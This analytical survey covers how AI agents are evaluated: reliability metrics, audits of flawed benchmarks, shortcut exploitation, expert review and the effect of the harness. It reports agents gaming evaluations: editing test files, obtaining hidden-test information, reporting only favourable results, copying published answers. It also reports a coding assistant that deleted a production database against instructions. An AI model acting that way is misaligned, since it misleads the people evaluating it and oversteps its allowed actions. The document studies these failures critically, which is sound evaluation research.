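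An agent can score high on consistency because it fails most tasks every time. Claude 3 Haiku scored 0.84 for outcome consistency on GAIA, the same as an agent with 79.2% accuracy, but its accuracy was 12.9%. An agent with accuracy that low can't score below (2 × 0.129 − 1)² = 0.55, however erratic it is, whereas an agent that solves half its tasks can score zero. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and suggest this is because larger models have more ways to solve a task. Consistent failure is a simpler explanation for some of these cases, so outcome consistency should always be reported with accuracy.

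Paraphrases harmed performance more than tool faults did. Averaged over the 15 agents and both benchmarks, robustness was 0.97 for tool faults, 0.95 for altered formats and 0.86 for paraphrases. Robustness to paraphrases was lower on GAIA (0.82) than on τ-bench (0.90). Rabanser and colleagues think this is because an airline agent has few valid actions to choose from, while an agent searching the web may follow a different line of search after a small misreading and never return to the right one. GPT-5.2 was an exception to the general pattern, since tool faults reduced its accuracy on GAIA by more than a third.

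GPT-5.5's calibration improved on both benchmarks, but its discrimination improved on τ-bench and worsened on GAIA. Results for other recent models were similarly mixed. These results don't give an owner reason to assume that a well-calibrated agent can flag its own likely mistakes.

Some of the calibration gain may come from higher accuracy rather than better self-assessment. Rabanser and colleagues report that every agent was severely overconfident on τ-bench. If an agent is overconfident at every confidence level, its average stated confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error, or about 88% for Claude 3 Haiku, 88% for GPT-5.2 and 91% for GPT-5.5. These models would then have been about equally confident, and their calibration would have improved mainly because their accuracy rose. On GAIA, GPT-5.2 can't have averaged more than about 52% confidence, so its confidence was somewhat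 lower on harder tasks. Reporting average confidence next to the calibration score would show whether the gain came from accuracy or self-assessment.

Newer models also broke fewer rules. GPT-5.5 broke a rule in about 6% of its τ-bench runs, a tenth of Claude 3 Haiku's rate. Incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violations across all models.

### Problems with the perturbations and the judge

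The near-perfect scores for tool faults say little about how well agents cope with broken tools, because most faults never reached them. In the pseudocode that Rabanser and colleagues print, the software around each call retries a failed one up to three times, with success probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. The agent sees an error only if all three retries fail:

0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021

So about 2% of calls returned an error, not 20%. An agent that makes 20 calls on a task has roughly a two-in-three chance of encountering no errors, but a paraphrase changed the instructions for the whole task. The finding that wording matters more than tool faults therefore applies to the fault rate and paraphrases tested, and longer outages could reverse it.

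Altered formats also had little effect, but renaming a field is a mild change. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test new versions of a tool or a reorganised database, both of which agents encounter in real use. Their changes were also in place from the start of each run, so the scores don't measure recovery from a change partway through.

The paraphrases have a different weakness. A fair test requires them to mean exactly the same as the original, and at least one doesn't. A sample question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. In one paraphrase, the user mentions that the tower is in France and asks for the population of Paris, which removes two steps the agent was supposed to work out. Other paraphrases may have dropped a detail and made a task harder or impossible. The filter that Rabanser and colleagues describe removed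 formatting debris and texts under ten characters, but it didn't check meaning. Some of the lost accuracy could therefore come from the paraphrases, so a person should read a sample of them before attributing the loss to the agents.

GPT-4o also served as the safety judge, checking the record of each run for broken rules and rating the severity of errors from 0 to 10. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that such a judge has reliability problems and leave human validation to future work. The conversion from ratings to weights is also lenient, because the judge's instructions class exposed personal data as high severity, rated 6 to 8, but the formula gives that range the medium weight of 0.5. For GPT-5.5 on τ-bench, the severity figure comes from only five violating runs, so one different judgement would change it noticeably.

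The study also used only one harness per benchmark, and a different one could have changed the scores. While preparing the final version, the team found that the GAIA harness lacked a component for reading spreadsheets, so agents had failed every task that involved one. Princeton HAL lists this among the faults it has since fixed. Such a bug makes an agent look more consistent because the agent fails the same tasks every time.

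Rabanser and colleagues argue that their metrics could have given early warning of several real failures. In 2025, for example, a coding assistant from the company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions not to. The severity metric covers irreversible actions like this. But the researchers didn't test the systems involved in these incidents, so their argument is plausible but rests on hindsight. A few runs on a fixed set of tasks can also easily miss a rare disaster.

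### Whether better agents make these metrics redundant

Reliability needs its own metrics because two imperfect agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways, as A and B do. An agent that solves every task would not need them, since it is perfectly consistent, and also perfectly calibrated if it always states full confidence. Rabanser and colleagues accept this, but argue that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that researchers keep making harder benchmarks as agents improve.

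The dashboard supports the objection more than this reply suggests. Across its 15 agents, accuracy and overall reliability have a correlation of about 0.92, so accuracy already predicts the reliability score well. Most of that comes from predictability, which has a correlation of 0.93 with accuracy, compared with about 0.54 for consistency and 0.31 for robustness. For example, three agents with accuracies between 50% and 53% had robustness scores of 0.85, 0.93 and 0.99. The separate metrics are therefore worth measuring, but the overall reliability score adds little to what accuracy already shows.

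How much unpredictable failures matter also depends on whether anyone checks the agent's work. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent which fails unpredictably on one task in ten can still be useful to a programmer who reviews its code. The same agent may be unacceptable if it issues refunds without review. A business using an agent for refunds might reasonably choose a less accurate one whose failures it can predict.

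She would also have to repeat the tests. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) holds that a claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, a stated range of operating conditions and evidence gathered under those conditions. That evidence is out of date once the model, its tools or its instructions change. Providers update their models often, so a shop that measured pass^5 in January may have a different agent by March, even if it changed nothing itself.

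The definition of failure matters most, because running a task again doesn't correct a mistake in the grader. Rabanser and colleagues warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing a goal its users don't share. Suppose the shop's agent refunds everyone who asks, and the grader counts each refund as a success. The agent does the same thing on every run, regardless of how the request is worded or the order data is formatted, and it correctly assigns a high probability to passing, so its reliability score would be close to perfect. A compliance rule against unjustified refunds could expose the problem, but only if someone had written it and included unjustified requests in the test.

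## Audits of agent benchmarks

Repeated runs don't correct a mistake in a grader, so somebody has to check the benchmark itself. Auditors read the tasks, the answer keys and the grading code, and often the transcripts of agents that passed or failed. An audit would give the online shop an estimate of the measurement error in its test score.

### A checklist applied to ten benchmarks

Zhu and colleagues based the Agentic Benchmark Checklist on task validity and outcome validity, and applied it to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity and seven in outcome validity. All ten fell short in how they reported results, and eight didn't acknowledge weaknesses in their design or implementation.

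SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, failed on task validity because an agent could change the files containing its tests and score 100% without doing any of the jobs. KernelBench, which tests agents on writing fast code for graphics processors, failed on outcome validity. Its grader ran each program on random numbers but never varied the data's shape or memory layout, so a program that broke on other shapes could still pass. Zhu and colleagues re-examined programs that another team had reported and found that the share counted as correct was about 31 percentage points too high.

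The 31 points are an error in real results, while SWE-Lancer's 100% is what a cheating agent could have scored, and Zhu and colleagues don't report that any agent did. The 38% on τ-bench's airline tasks likewise came from a deliberately useless agent, one that did nothing. An ordinary agent gains from the fault that allowed this score only when it leaves an impossible request alone without understanding why it should.

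Correcting a benchmark gives a better idea of how much its faults mattered. CVE-Bench tests whether agents can break into vulnerable web software. For one kind of attack, its grader looked for a certain command in a log but didn't check that the command had run. Fixing this removed an overestimate of 32.5 points. Agents could also trigger the success signal for another attack without carrying it out, and preventing this lowered their success rates by 10%.

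Faults can also make agents look worse than they are. OSWorld tests whether agents can use a computer, and some of its tasks rely on live websites. By the time of the audit, changes to those sites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in the browser section. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this lowered the score of a leading open agent by 28 points. But 13 out of 46 is 28%, so the estimate is right only if the agent would have passed all 13 broken tasks.

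One weakness of the checklist is that some of its verdicts rely on developers' descriptions of their own benchmarks. For example, τ-bench's answer keys passed as correct because the τ-bench paper describes a manual check.

### Wrong answer keys and unfair tests

Later auditors found many errors in those keys. Princeton HAL's page *τ-bench (airline, original)* warns that 24 of the 50 airline tasks have known faults in their grading or instructions. According to the companion page for the corrected set, *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, some keys contain the wrong passenger details, and others require the agent to cancel flights that the airline's policy forbids it to cancel. Some requests are ambiguous, and some are impossible because they refer to dates in the past.

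An agent that follows the policy fails any task whose answer key violates it. If a perfect agent failed all 24 faulty tasks out of the 50, it would score 52%. Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26 tasks, so their accuracy figures aren't comparable with older scores on all 50.

SWE-bench Verified has had more influence than τ-bench, because AI companies routinely reported scores on it when they released new models. In each task, the agent gets a bug report from a public software project and has to fix the bug. Hidden tests then check that the bug is gone and that everything else still works. OpenAI built the benchmark in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 candidate tasks and keeping 500.

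OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported a new audit of the 138 tasks, out of those 500, that o3, an older OpenAI model, hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. For example, one task's tests fail any solution that doesn't include a function called "get_annotation", which the bug report never mentions. Another 26 had tests for features that the task description left out. The remaining seven had other problems.

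The auditors found faults in 82 of the 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks they reviewed, or 59.4%. This rate can't be applied to the whole benchmark, because they chose tasks that a model had trouble with. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark, and the auditors did not review the other 362 tasks. If all of those were sound, an agent could score at most 83.6% without passing a faulty task. The best published score was already 80.9%, which left little room for improvement without passing faulty tasks.

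The choice of tasks also determined which errors the auditors could find. An agent may keep failing a task because its tests are too strict, but tests that are too lenient are mostly found among the tasks it passes. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents passed 5.2% of SWE-bench Verified tasks without a correct fix. OpenAI's audit would have missed most such cases.

Some models passed tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. GPT-5.2 solved 31 of them, and in at least one case its written reasoning included a memorised detail from the project's release notes. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks for up to 15 turns each. All three could reproduce original fixes or exact wording from some tasks, evidently because these were in their training data. GPT-5 had access to the answers, so its questions could have leaked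 them, although a further model checked the strongest cases for this. OpenAI doesn't report what share of tasks each model had memorised, so the audit doesn't show how much memorisation raised the scores.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark built in a similar way. It later withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of Pro's 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. Agents investigated these tasks and a researcher made the final decision, finding 200 broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and their judgements implied that 249 were broken, or 34.1%. The engineers could consult the automated analysis after forming an initial view, so the two counts aren't fully independent. Neither review covered the 445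 tasks that the filter passed.

This time, the auditors found some faults that could lower scores and others that could raise them. Many tests were too strict or checked for things the instructions left out, and some instructions pointed to the wrong behaviour. Other tests covered so little of the requested feature that an incomplete fix could pass. Engineers named this low coverage as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, but the investigating agents did so in only 4.1%. A company that relied only on agents to check its tests would therefore have been more likely to miss the faults that inflate scores.

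The best pass rate on Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model that scores 80.3% has passed about 587 tasks, but if 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound. The model must then have passed at least 56 broken tasks, or at least 105 if the engineers' count is right. Some of those passes may be correct solutions that happened to meet a strict test's requirements. Others may be incomplete fixes or answers the model remembered, and the score counts all of these passes equally.

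### When success no longer requires the ability

A benchmark can have correct answer keys and careful tests and still reward the wrong thing, because agents can search the web, read files and run programs while they work. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a condition called protocol validity. The protocol is everything between the task and the score, including what the agent can see and change, what feedback it gets and how the grader awards credit. A score supports a claim about an ability only if the agent needs that ability to succeed under the protocol.

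Their audit looks for a chain of three steps, which they call expose, exploit and mislead. Suppose a developer at the online shop leaves a field in the test database that lists the correct refund for each ticket. The protocol exposes the answer. An agent exploits this if it copies the field when it should be working out the refund from the shop's policy. The score misleads if the grader gives full credit and the owner takes it as proof that the agent understands the policy. To measure the damage, Shao and colleagues define the mislead gap:

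G = S_exploit − S_intended

S_exploit is the score obtained through the shortcut, and S_intended is the score on the same task without it. If the shop's agent scores 0.90 with the field in place and 0.60 after the developer removes it, the gap is 0.30.

Auditors need to establish separately whether an agent could exploit a task, whether it did, and whether its score is misleading. In one programming task, the agent could have read the expected results, but it ignored them and wrote a genuine solution, so its score was sound. A score can also be misleading when the agent exploits nothing. In a WildClawBench task, an agent read a book chapter and stopped without writing the required summary, and the grader gave the empty submission full marks.

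Shao and colleagues audited 2,385 traces, or records of runs, from 15 benchmarks. They found 431 with a shortcut or scoring fault that could affect the score, and 331 of these came from one benchmark, Frontier Science. Its questions are based on published research, and agents often found the source paper and copied its solution. Searching the web didn't break any rules, but in those cases the score measured how well the agent could find a paper rather than its scientific reasoning, which the benchmark was supposed to measure.

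The 331 misleading passes are 67.0% of the 494 traces audited from Frontier Science, all from runs that passed. The two models tested, GPT-5.5 and Kimi-k2.6, made 960 attempts in total. GPT-5.5 passed 59% of its attempts and Kimi-k2.6 passed 44%. If every misleading pass counted as a failure, these rates would drop to about 21% and 13%. This correction is harsh because a model that copied an answer might have found it unaided.

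The rates for other benchmarks measure different things. The audit reports shortcuts in 24 of the 36 tasks in AutoLab, a benchmark of research and engineering problems, but several agents didn't use them. For SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and three other benchmarks, the auditors looked only at traces that already seemed suspicious, so the 21.7% they found for SWE-bench Verified can't be used to estimate how often agents exploit it. They found nothing in five sets of traces.

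A language model, by default GPT-5.5, decided whether each trace contained a misleading score. It had to cite specific lines in the record, and a separate check rejected citations that didn't exist. On 53 hand-labelled Frontier Science traces, the model found 29 of 38 copied solutions and wrongly flagged 2 of 12 genuine ones. The other three were answers from memory, which the test didn't count as copying. The missed cases suggest that 67.0% may be an undercount. False positives would matter more on a benchmark where copying is rare, because even a few could outnumber the real cases.

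The inflation of 0.45 to 1.00 that Shao and colleagues report comes from only five cases in which they had a score to compare with:

| Case | Mislead gap | Where the comparison comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Empty summary in WildClawBench | 1.00 | The grader rescored it after checking that the submission was valid |
| Loophole in an EdgeBench grader | 0.859 | The benchmark's developers reported both scores |
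| Excessive feedback in EdgeBench | 0.835 | The benchmark's developers reported both scores |
| Predictable data in a causal-discovery task | 0.621 | The auditors built the case to test their method |
| Copied papers in Frontier Science | 0.447 | Runs that closely matched the source paper against other runs |

These cases show that a shortcut can account for most of a score, but not how much a typical score is inflated. The Frontier Science figure is exactly the difference between the average for runs that matched the paper (0.850) and the average for the rest (0.403), although Shao and colleagues describe it as the effect of removing access to the answer. Other differences between the two groups of runs could account for part of it.

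Developers can block many of these ways of cheating. In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) first gave agents 12 scientific tasks with the original code and data and asked them to improve the reported results. In five tasks, the agents gamed the evaluation, such as by reporting only favourable results or using the test data to choose between models. The team then built a larger benchmark in which agents never saw the test data, a separate agent calculated the score, and another inspected each run for cheating. The inspecting agents flagged no runs. They had caught every known case from the first trial, which makes this result more credible. But the team had also repaired the code and changed the set of tasks, so comparing the two trials doesn't isolate the effect of hiding the test data.

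A valid protocol can become invalid when a stronger agent finds a shortcut that earlier agents missed, so Shao and colleagues recommend a new audit whenever the agent, the tasks, the harness or the grader changes.

### How to score an agent that cheats

Once auditors know that an agent cheated on some tasks, they still have to decide how to score those attempts. Suppose an agent solves five of ten tasks honestly, cheats on three and fails two. It scores 50% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success and 71% (five out of seven) if the auditors discard the three attempts.

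The choice had a far larger effect when METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of software task the model completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person needs. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In some attempts, for example, it obtained information about hidden tests.

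| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The three estimates use the same runs, but the highest is at least 24 times the lowest. This is partly because discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more.

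None of the three rules gives a clean measure of what the model can do. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, although it may just have found an easier way. Counting it as success credits the model with programming ability for finding a flaw in the test. Discarding the attempts leaves only the tasks on which the model didn't cheat, which may differ from the others. METR doesn't regard any of the figures as a robust measurement. It judged that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals, based on the general trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied.

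Counting cheating as failure usually makes sense for someone deciding whether to use an agent, because a shop gains nothing from an agent that could issue correct refunds but fakes them instead. Someone assessing how dangerous a model might be needs to know what it is capable of, and the same rule could make the model look safer than it is. In both cases, the evaluator should report how often the agent cheated alongside the score. METR believes that this rate depends partly on the wording of the task and the prompts in the harness.

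### One model in two harnesses

A score can also change greatly with the harness, even when nobody cheats and the grader makes no mistakes. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which an agent has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. The score depends on how efficiently it plays compared with people. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, published results for GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model's best scores were 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with the other.

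The Standard harness is the same for every company's models. Between moves, it retains only the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter uses memory features that the model's developer designed. It preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long histories so that the model can keep using what it learned. ARC Prize ran both at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

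| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

At maximum reasoning effort, the Provider Adapter added 36 points. Effort mattered much more with the Standard harness, where scores varied by 45 points between effort levels, than with the Provider Adapter, where they varied by about three. A researcher who tested only one harness would have misjudged how much effort mattered with the other.

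OpenAI argued in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), that the benchmark understated its models. It explained that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long. Changing both settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an obvious interest in the higher score, but its argument is sound for predicting how its products perform, because they use the changed settings.

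ARC Prize has a good reason to keep the Standard harness too, since it allows models from different companies to be compared under the same conditions. But comparing scores from different harnesses can mislead. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the Provider Adapter to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% with the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, so the reports overstated its lead by 37 points. ARC Prize now labels each result with the harness used. The online shop will run its agent in one particular harness, and the score from that harness should guide its decision.

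### A valid score under other conditions

An audit can remove measurement error, but it can't show how far conditions in use differ from those in the test. Even a perfectly graded test would have overstated the shop agent's success in use by 20 points, because real customers brought more disputed charges than the test included.

The same limit applies to much larger benchmarks. By ARC Prize's count, Astra needed fewer moves than the typical human player on 96% of levels. But ARC Prize notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and don't represent the complexity of the real world. Mastering all of them wouldn't show that an agent can handle an angry customer well.

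SWE-bench tasks resemble real work more closely because they come from real bug reports. But OpenAI points out that those reports were often part of a long exchange between programmers, and the benchmark replaces that exchange with a single written description. Even with perfect tests, a passing fix shows only that the software now behaves as the tests require. Someone would still have to ask the project's maintainers whether they would accept the fix, since they might reject it for reasons the tests don't cover.

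## Benchmark scores compared with expert acceptance

Maintainers decide which proposed changes go into an open-source project's code. In March 2026, METR published a study of how often maintainers would reject fixes that SWE-bench Verified counts as correct.

### Maintainers review fixes that passed the tests

METR recruited four maintainers from three projects that together supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. Two worked on scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one on Sphinx (a documentation generator), and one on pytest (a testing tool). They reviewed 296 patches (proposed code changes) by five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's hidden tests and 31 had failed.

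METR didn't tell the maintainers who had written each patch, although it concedes that they might have guessed from the style. The maintainers either accepted each patch or requested changes, as they would in their normal work. For its main analysis, METR assumed that they would reject every patch that failed the tests.

Reviewers can be inconsistent or too strict, so METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted in the past. The maintainers accepted only about 68% of these. METR therefore divided each agent's acceptance rate by this human baseline:

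adjusted acceptance = agent's acceptance rate / acceptance rate of human patches

An agent with an acceptance rate of 34% gets 34/68, or 50%. Test scores stay the same because all the human patches pass the tests.

On average, the models' test scores were 24.2 percentage points higher than their adjusted acceptance rates and 34.9 points higher than their unadjusted ones. These gaps imply an average test score of about 57.6%, an unadjusted acceptance rate of 22.7% and an adjusted rate of 33.4%. Even after the adjustment, about four in ten patches that passed the tests would be rejected, a share METR summarizes as "roughly half".

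The gap between benchmark scores and expert acceptance was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so pytest's larger gap may reflect higher project standards or just a stricter reviewer. METR reports a standard error of 2.7 points for the average gap, but this accounts only for uncertainty from the choice of patches. A different group of four maintainers could have produced a noticeably different average.

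### What the human baseline assumes

METR's division is exact only if maintainers never accept a bad patch. Let q be the share of an agent's patches that deserve acceptance, s the probability that a maintainer accepts a deserving patch, and f the probability that a maintainer accepts an undeserving one. Then

acceptance rate = q × s + (1 − q) × f, so q = (acceptance rate − f) / (s − f)

If maintainers accept 68% of good patches and no bad ones, an overall acceptance rate of 34% means that 50% of the patches are good, which matches METR's figure. If maintainers also accept 10% of bad patches, the share of good patches is only (34 − 10)/(68 − 10), or 41%. METR didn't measure how often maintainers accept bad patches, but it could have done so by including patches with known faults.

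Other errors could make agents look worse than they are. The human patches are already part of the projects, so a maintainer might have recognised some and accepted them more readily. That would raise the baseline and lower every agent's adjusted score.

The baseline is also imprecise because it comes from only 47 patches. Its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 55% to 81%, and METR's published intervals don't include this uncertainty. Over that range, the average gap would vary from about 16 to 30 points. The study is good evidence that test scores overstated acceptance on these projects, but weaker evidence of the size of the gap.

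METR found only suggestive evidence that the gap between test scores and expert acceptance is growing. Adjusted acceptance rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR left out GPT-5, the only one of the five models that wasn't state of the art on release, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. On scikit-learn alone, acceptance rose faster than test scores.

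### Reasons for rejection

The maintainers rejected some patches for failing to solve the problem or breaking other code, and others for poor quality, such as being too long or ignoring the project's conventions. Of the patches reviewed, 60 from Claude Opus 4 passed the tests, compared with 51 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but Opus 4's acceptance rate was hardly higher. Most of the improvement in test results came from patches that now passed but still had poor code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on code quality.

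METR's *Research Update* of August 2025 had found a larger gap on harder work. METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from its trial of developer productivity. The original human solutions to these tasks averaged over 500 changed lines, compared with about 17 in the later study. The agent passed the human-written tests in 38% of runs. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its patches and found none ready to merge into the project's code.

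Only four of those 15 patches had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar faults, and one didn't implement the core function correctly. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a patch that had passed, compared with 1.3 hours to complete the average task from scratch. A rejected patch can therefore still save time, which an acceptance rate doesn't show. METR's staff made these rough estimates without the original programmers.

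The later study asked maintainers to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents. Other conditions worked against them. Each agent had only one attempt, while a human contributor can usually revise a patch after a reviewer's comments. METR therefore doesn't claim the agents were incapable of acceptable work, and expects better instructions would fix many of the quality problems. The maintainers also lacked the automated checks that normally run on each change. No model in the study was newer than late 2025, so its figures shouldn't be applied to current agents.

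### Whether acceptance is the intended outcome

Maintainers rejected 32% of patches that their own projects had once accepted, so acceptance isn't a perfect measure of whether a patch is good. Standards may have changed, or a different maintainer may have made the original decision. Most of the disagreement seems to be about small details, because the maintainers rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to being acceptable. When METR repeated its comparison with this 80% mark as the passing threshold, the agents' scores were again about half of their test scores, so the gap isn't only due to objections over small details.

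A maintainer's approval is a proxy for the goal of software that works and stays easy to maintain. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Merged, Not Measured*, tested this proxy for one kind of work. They collected 1,262 attempts by coding agents to make public software faster, and reran 30 that maintainers had merged. Eighteen delivered the claimed improvement, three delivered less, and nine brought no significant gain or slowed the program down. Fourteen of the 30 also changed what the program did on inputs that no test covered. All 30 included a change to the project's tests, so these shares may not hold for other merged fixes.

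Claims that a program runs faster are tedious to check. In one case, an agent reported making a function 85 times faster, and a maintainer merged the change 1.1 hours later, though no one reported repeating the measurement. Qi and colleagues found that acceptance depended heavily on the agent's record in the project, rising from 31–37% to 70% with a better record. Acceptance was no higher for fixes that came with tests. A good record may be a sensible reason to trust an agent, but a merge based on that trust is partly a judgement of the agent's earlier work.

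Merge rates on public projects also can't be compared directly with METR's results. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) reports that projects merged 71.48% of 33,596 changes proposed by agents, but this combines different kinds of work, including documentation (84% merged) and bug fixes (64%). People also chose which jobs to give the agents and could ask for revisions.

### Researchers judge answers to their own questions

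In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) asked researchers to judge agents' work on questions the researchers had already studied, because there are no hidden tests for the quality of a research paper. The questions came from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public, so the agents couldn't have memorised or looked up the answers. For each question, an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and rented computers to produce a paper. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results as conference reviewers.

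The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The lower-scoring paper was about detecting distribution shift that lowers a model's accuracy. The agent tried several signals from inside the model, found that none worked well, and concluded that no such signal could. The reviewer called this a "proof by example" fallacy. The agent also proposed a different detector, which scored 0.76 on artificial shifts but only 0.60 on real ones. Guessing would score 0.5.

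The agents reviewed the literature, repaired failing machines and ran hundreds of experiments with almost no human help. They were much worse at recognising that their evidence was too weak or that they should start again. When their tests failed, they narrowed their claims and added caveats. A grader that checked only whether the experiments ran would have missed these faults.

AI reviewers found many of the same problems. The agents' own review tool never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds, though its usual verdict, "weak reject", was milder than the human experts' verdicts. It also mixed the worst faults in with many minor ones, and the agents gave all of them similar weight. Since both papers were bad, the experiment can't show whether the tool recognises poor research or rejects everything. Researchers would have to include good papers to find out, as METR did with human patches.

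Two papers are far too few to estimate a success rate. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge these limits, and disclose that some of the core team were known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. They repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different harness and saw nearly all the same failures, so a fault in the first harness is less likely to have caused them.

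Blind peer review would remove some of this bias, but it is inconsistent. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which NeurIPS gave the same papers to two committees, which disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A second review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. One acceptance is therefore weak evidence that an agent can do research, especially if its developer submitted many papers and reported only the accepted ones.

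### How often expert graders agree

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, measured agreement between experts across a much wider range of work. Their benchmark for OpenAI has 220 public tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a legal document or a sales forecast. A grader from the same occupation compares a model's work with a human professional's, without being told which is which. The grader's verdict H is 1 if the model's work is better, 0 if the human's is better and 0.5 for a tie. For two graders of the same work,

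agreement = average of 1 − |H₁ − H₂|

The experts' agreement was 70.8%, counting opposite verdicts as 0 and a tie paired with a preference as 0.5. Two people choosing winners by coin toss would reach 50%.

A simple model helps to interpret that figure. Suppose every comparison has a correct winner, there are no ties, and each grader independently picks the winner with probability a. They agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

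a² + (1 − a)² = 0.708

which gives a ≈ 0.82. One expert would be wrong nearly one time in five, while the majority verdict of three would be right about 92% of the time. In practice, some disagreements have no correct answer because experts value style and layout differently. More graders then give a better estimate of how many experts would prefer the work, but they don't remove the disagreement.

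OpenAI's automated grader agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time, only about five points less than the experts agreed with each other. But under the same assumptions, it would pick the correct winner about 74% of the time, compared with 82% for an expert. It also agreed with experts less often on work by OpenAI's more capable models, a systematic error that averaging thousands of verdicts doesn't remove. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to earlier evidence that models favour their own output.

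A win rate also doesn't show how bad the losing work was, or whether another expert would agree that it lost. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to look again at work by GPT-5 that had lost to a human's. In 23% of these ratings, the expert thought GPT-5's work was better. In about 29%, the expert judged it bad or catastrophic, and in most of the rest, usable but weaker than the human's.

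### The cost of expert review

On average, an expert took 109 minutes to review a piece of work from GDPval, at a cost of $86, and 404 minutes to do the task from scratch, at a cost of $361. For its main results, OpenAI collected nine comparisons per task, or 1,980 for each model. At $86 each, these would cost about $170,000 per model, though an expert probably needs less time to grade a task a second time.

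Review also reduces what an agent saves in use. Suppose an expert checks each piece of work and redoes it if it isn't better than a human's. The expected time is

model's time + review time + (1 − win rate) × human's time

GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes per task and had a win rate of 39%, so the total time per task is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes. The model alone was about 90 times faster than a person, but the whole process, including review and repairs, was only 1.12 times faster.

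Experts can reuse their effort by writing down their standards once and applying them automatically to every new agent. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of this kind from Cognition, a company that sells a coding agent. Maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each of its 150 tasks, writing requirements that tests and a language model check. A patch that violates any essential requirement scores zero.

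In one task, the agent had to send all warnings through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and the old method for the rest. The output was the same, but a later change to the function could have affected only the first line, so the patch failed, although an ordinary test of the output would have passed it. Cognition claims, by its own figures, that its benchmark makes 81% fewer grading errors of one kind than SWE-bench Pro, but Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* rates the Cognition benchmark "Not enough info". Written standards also need updating when maintainers change their minds or an agent finds a way around the rules.

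### Correcting a large automatic score with a small review

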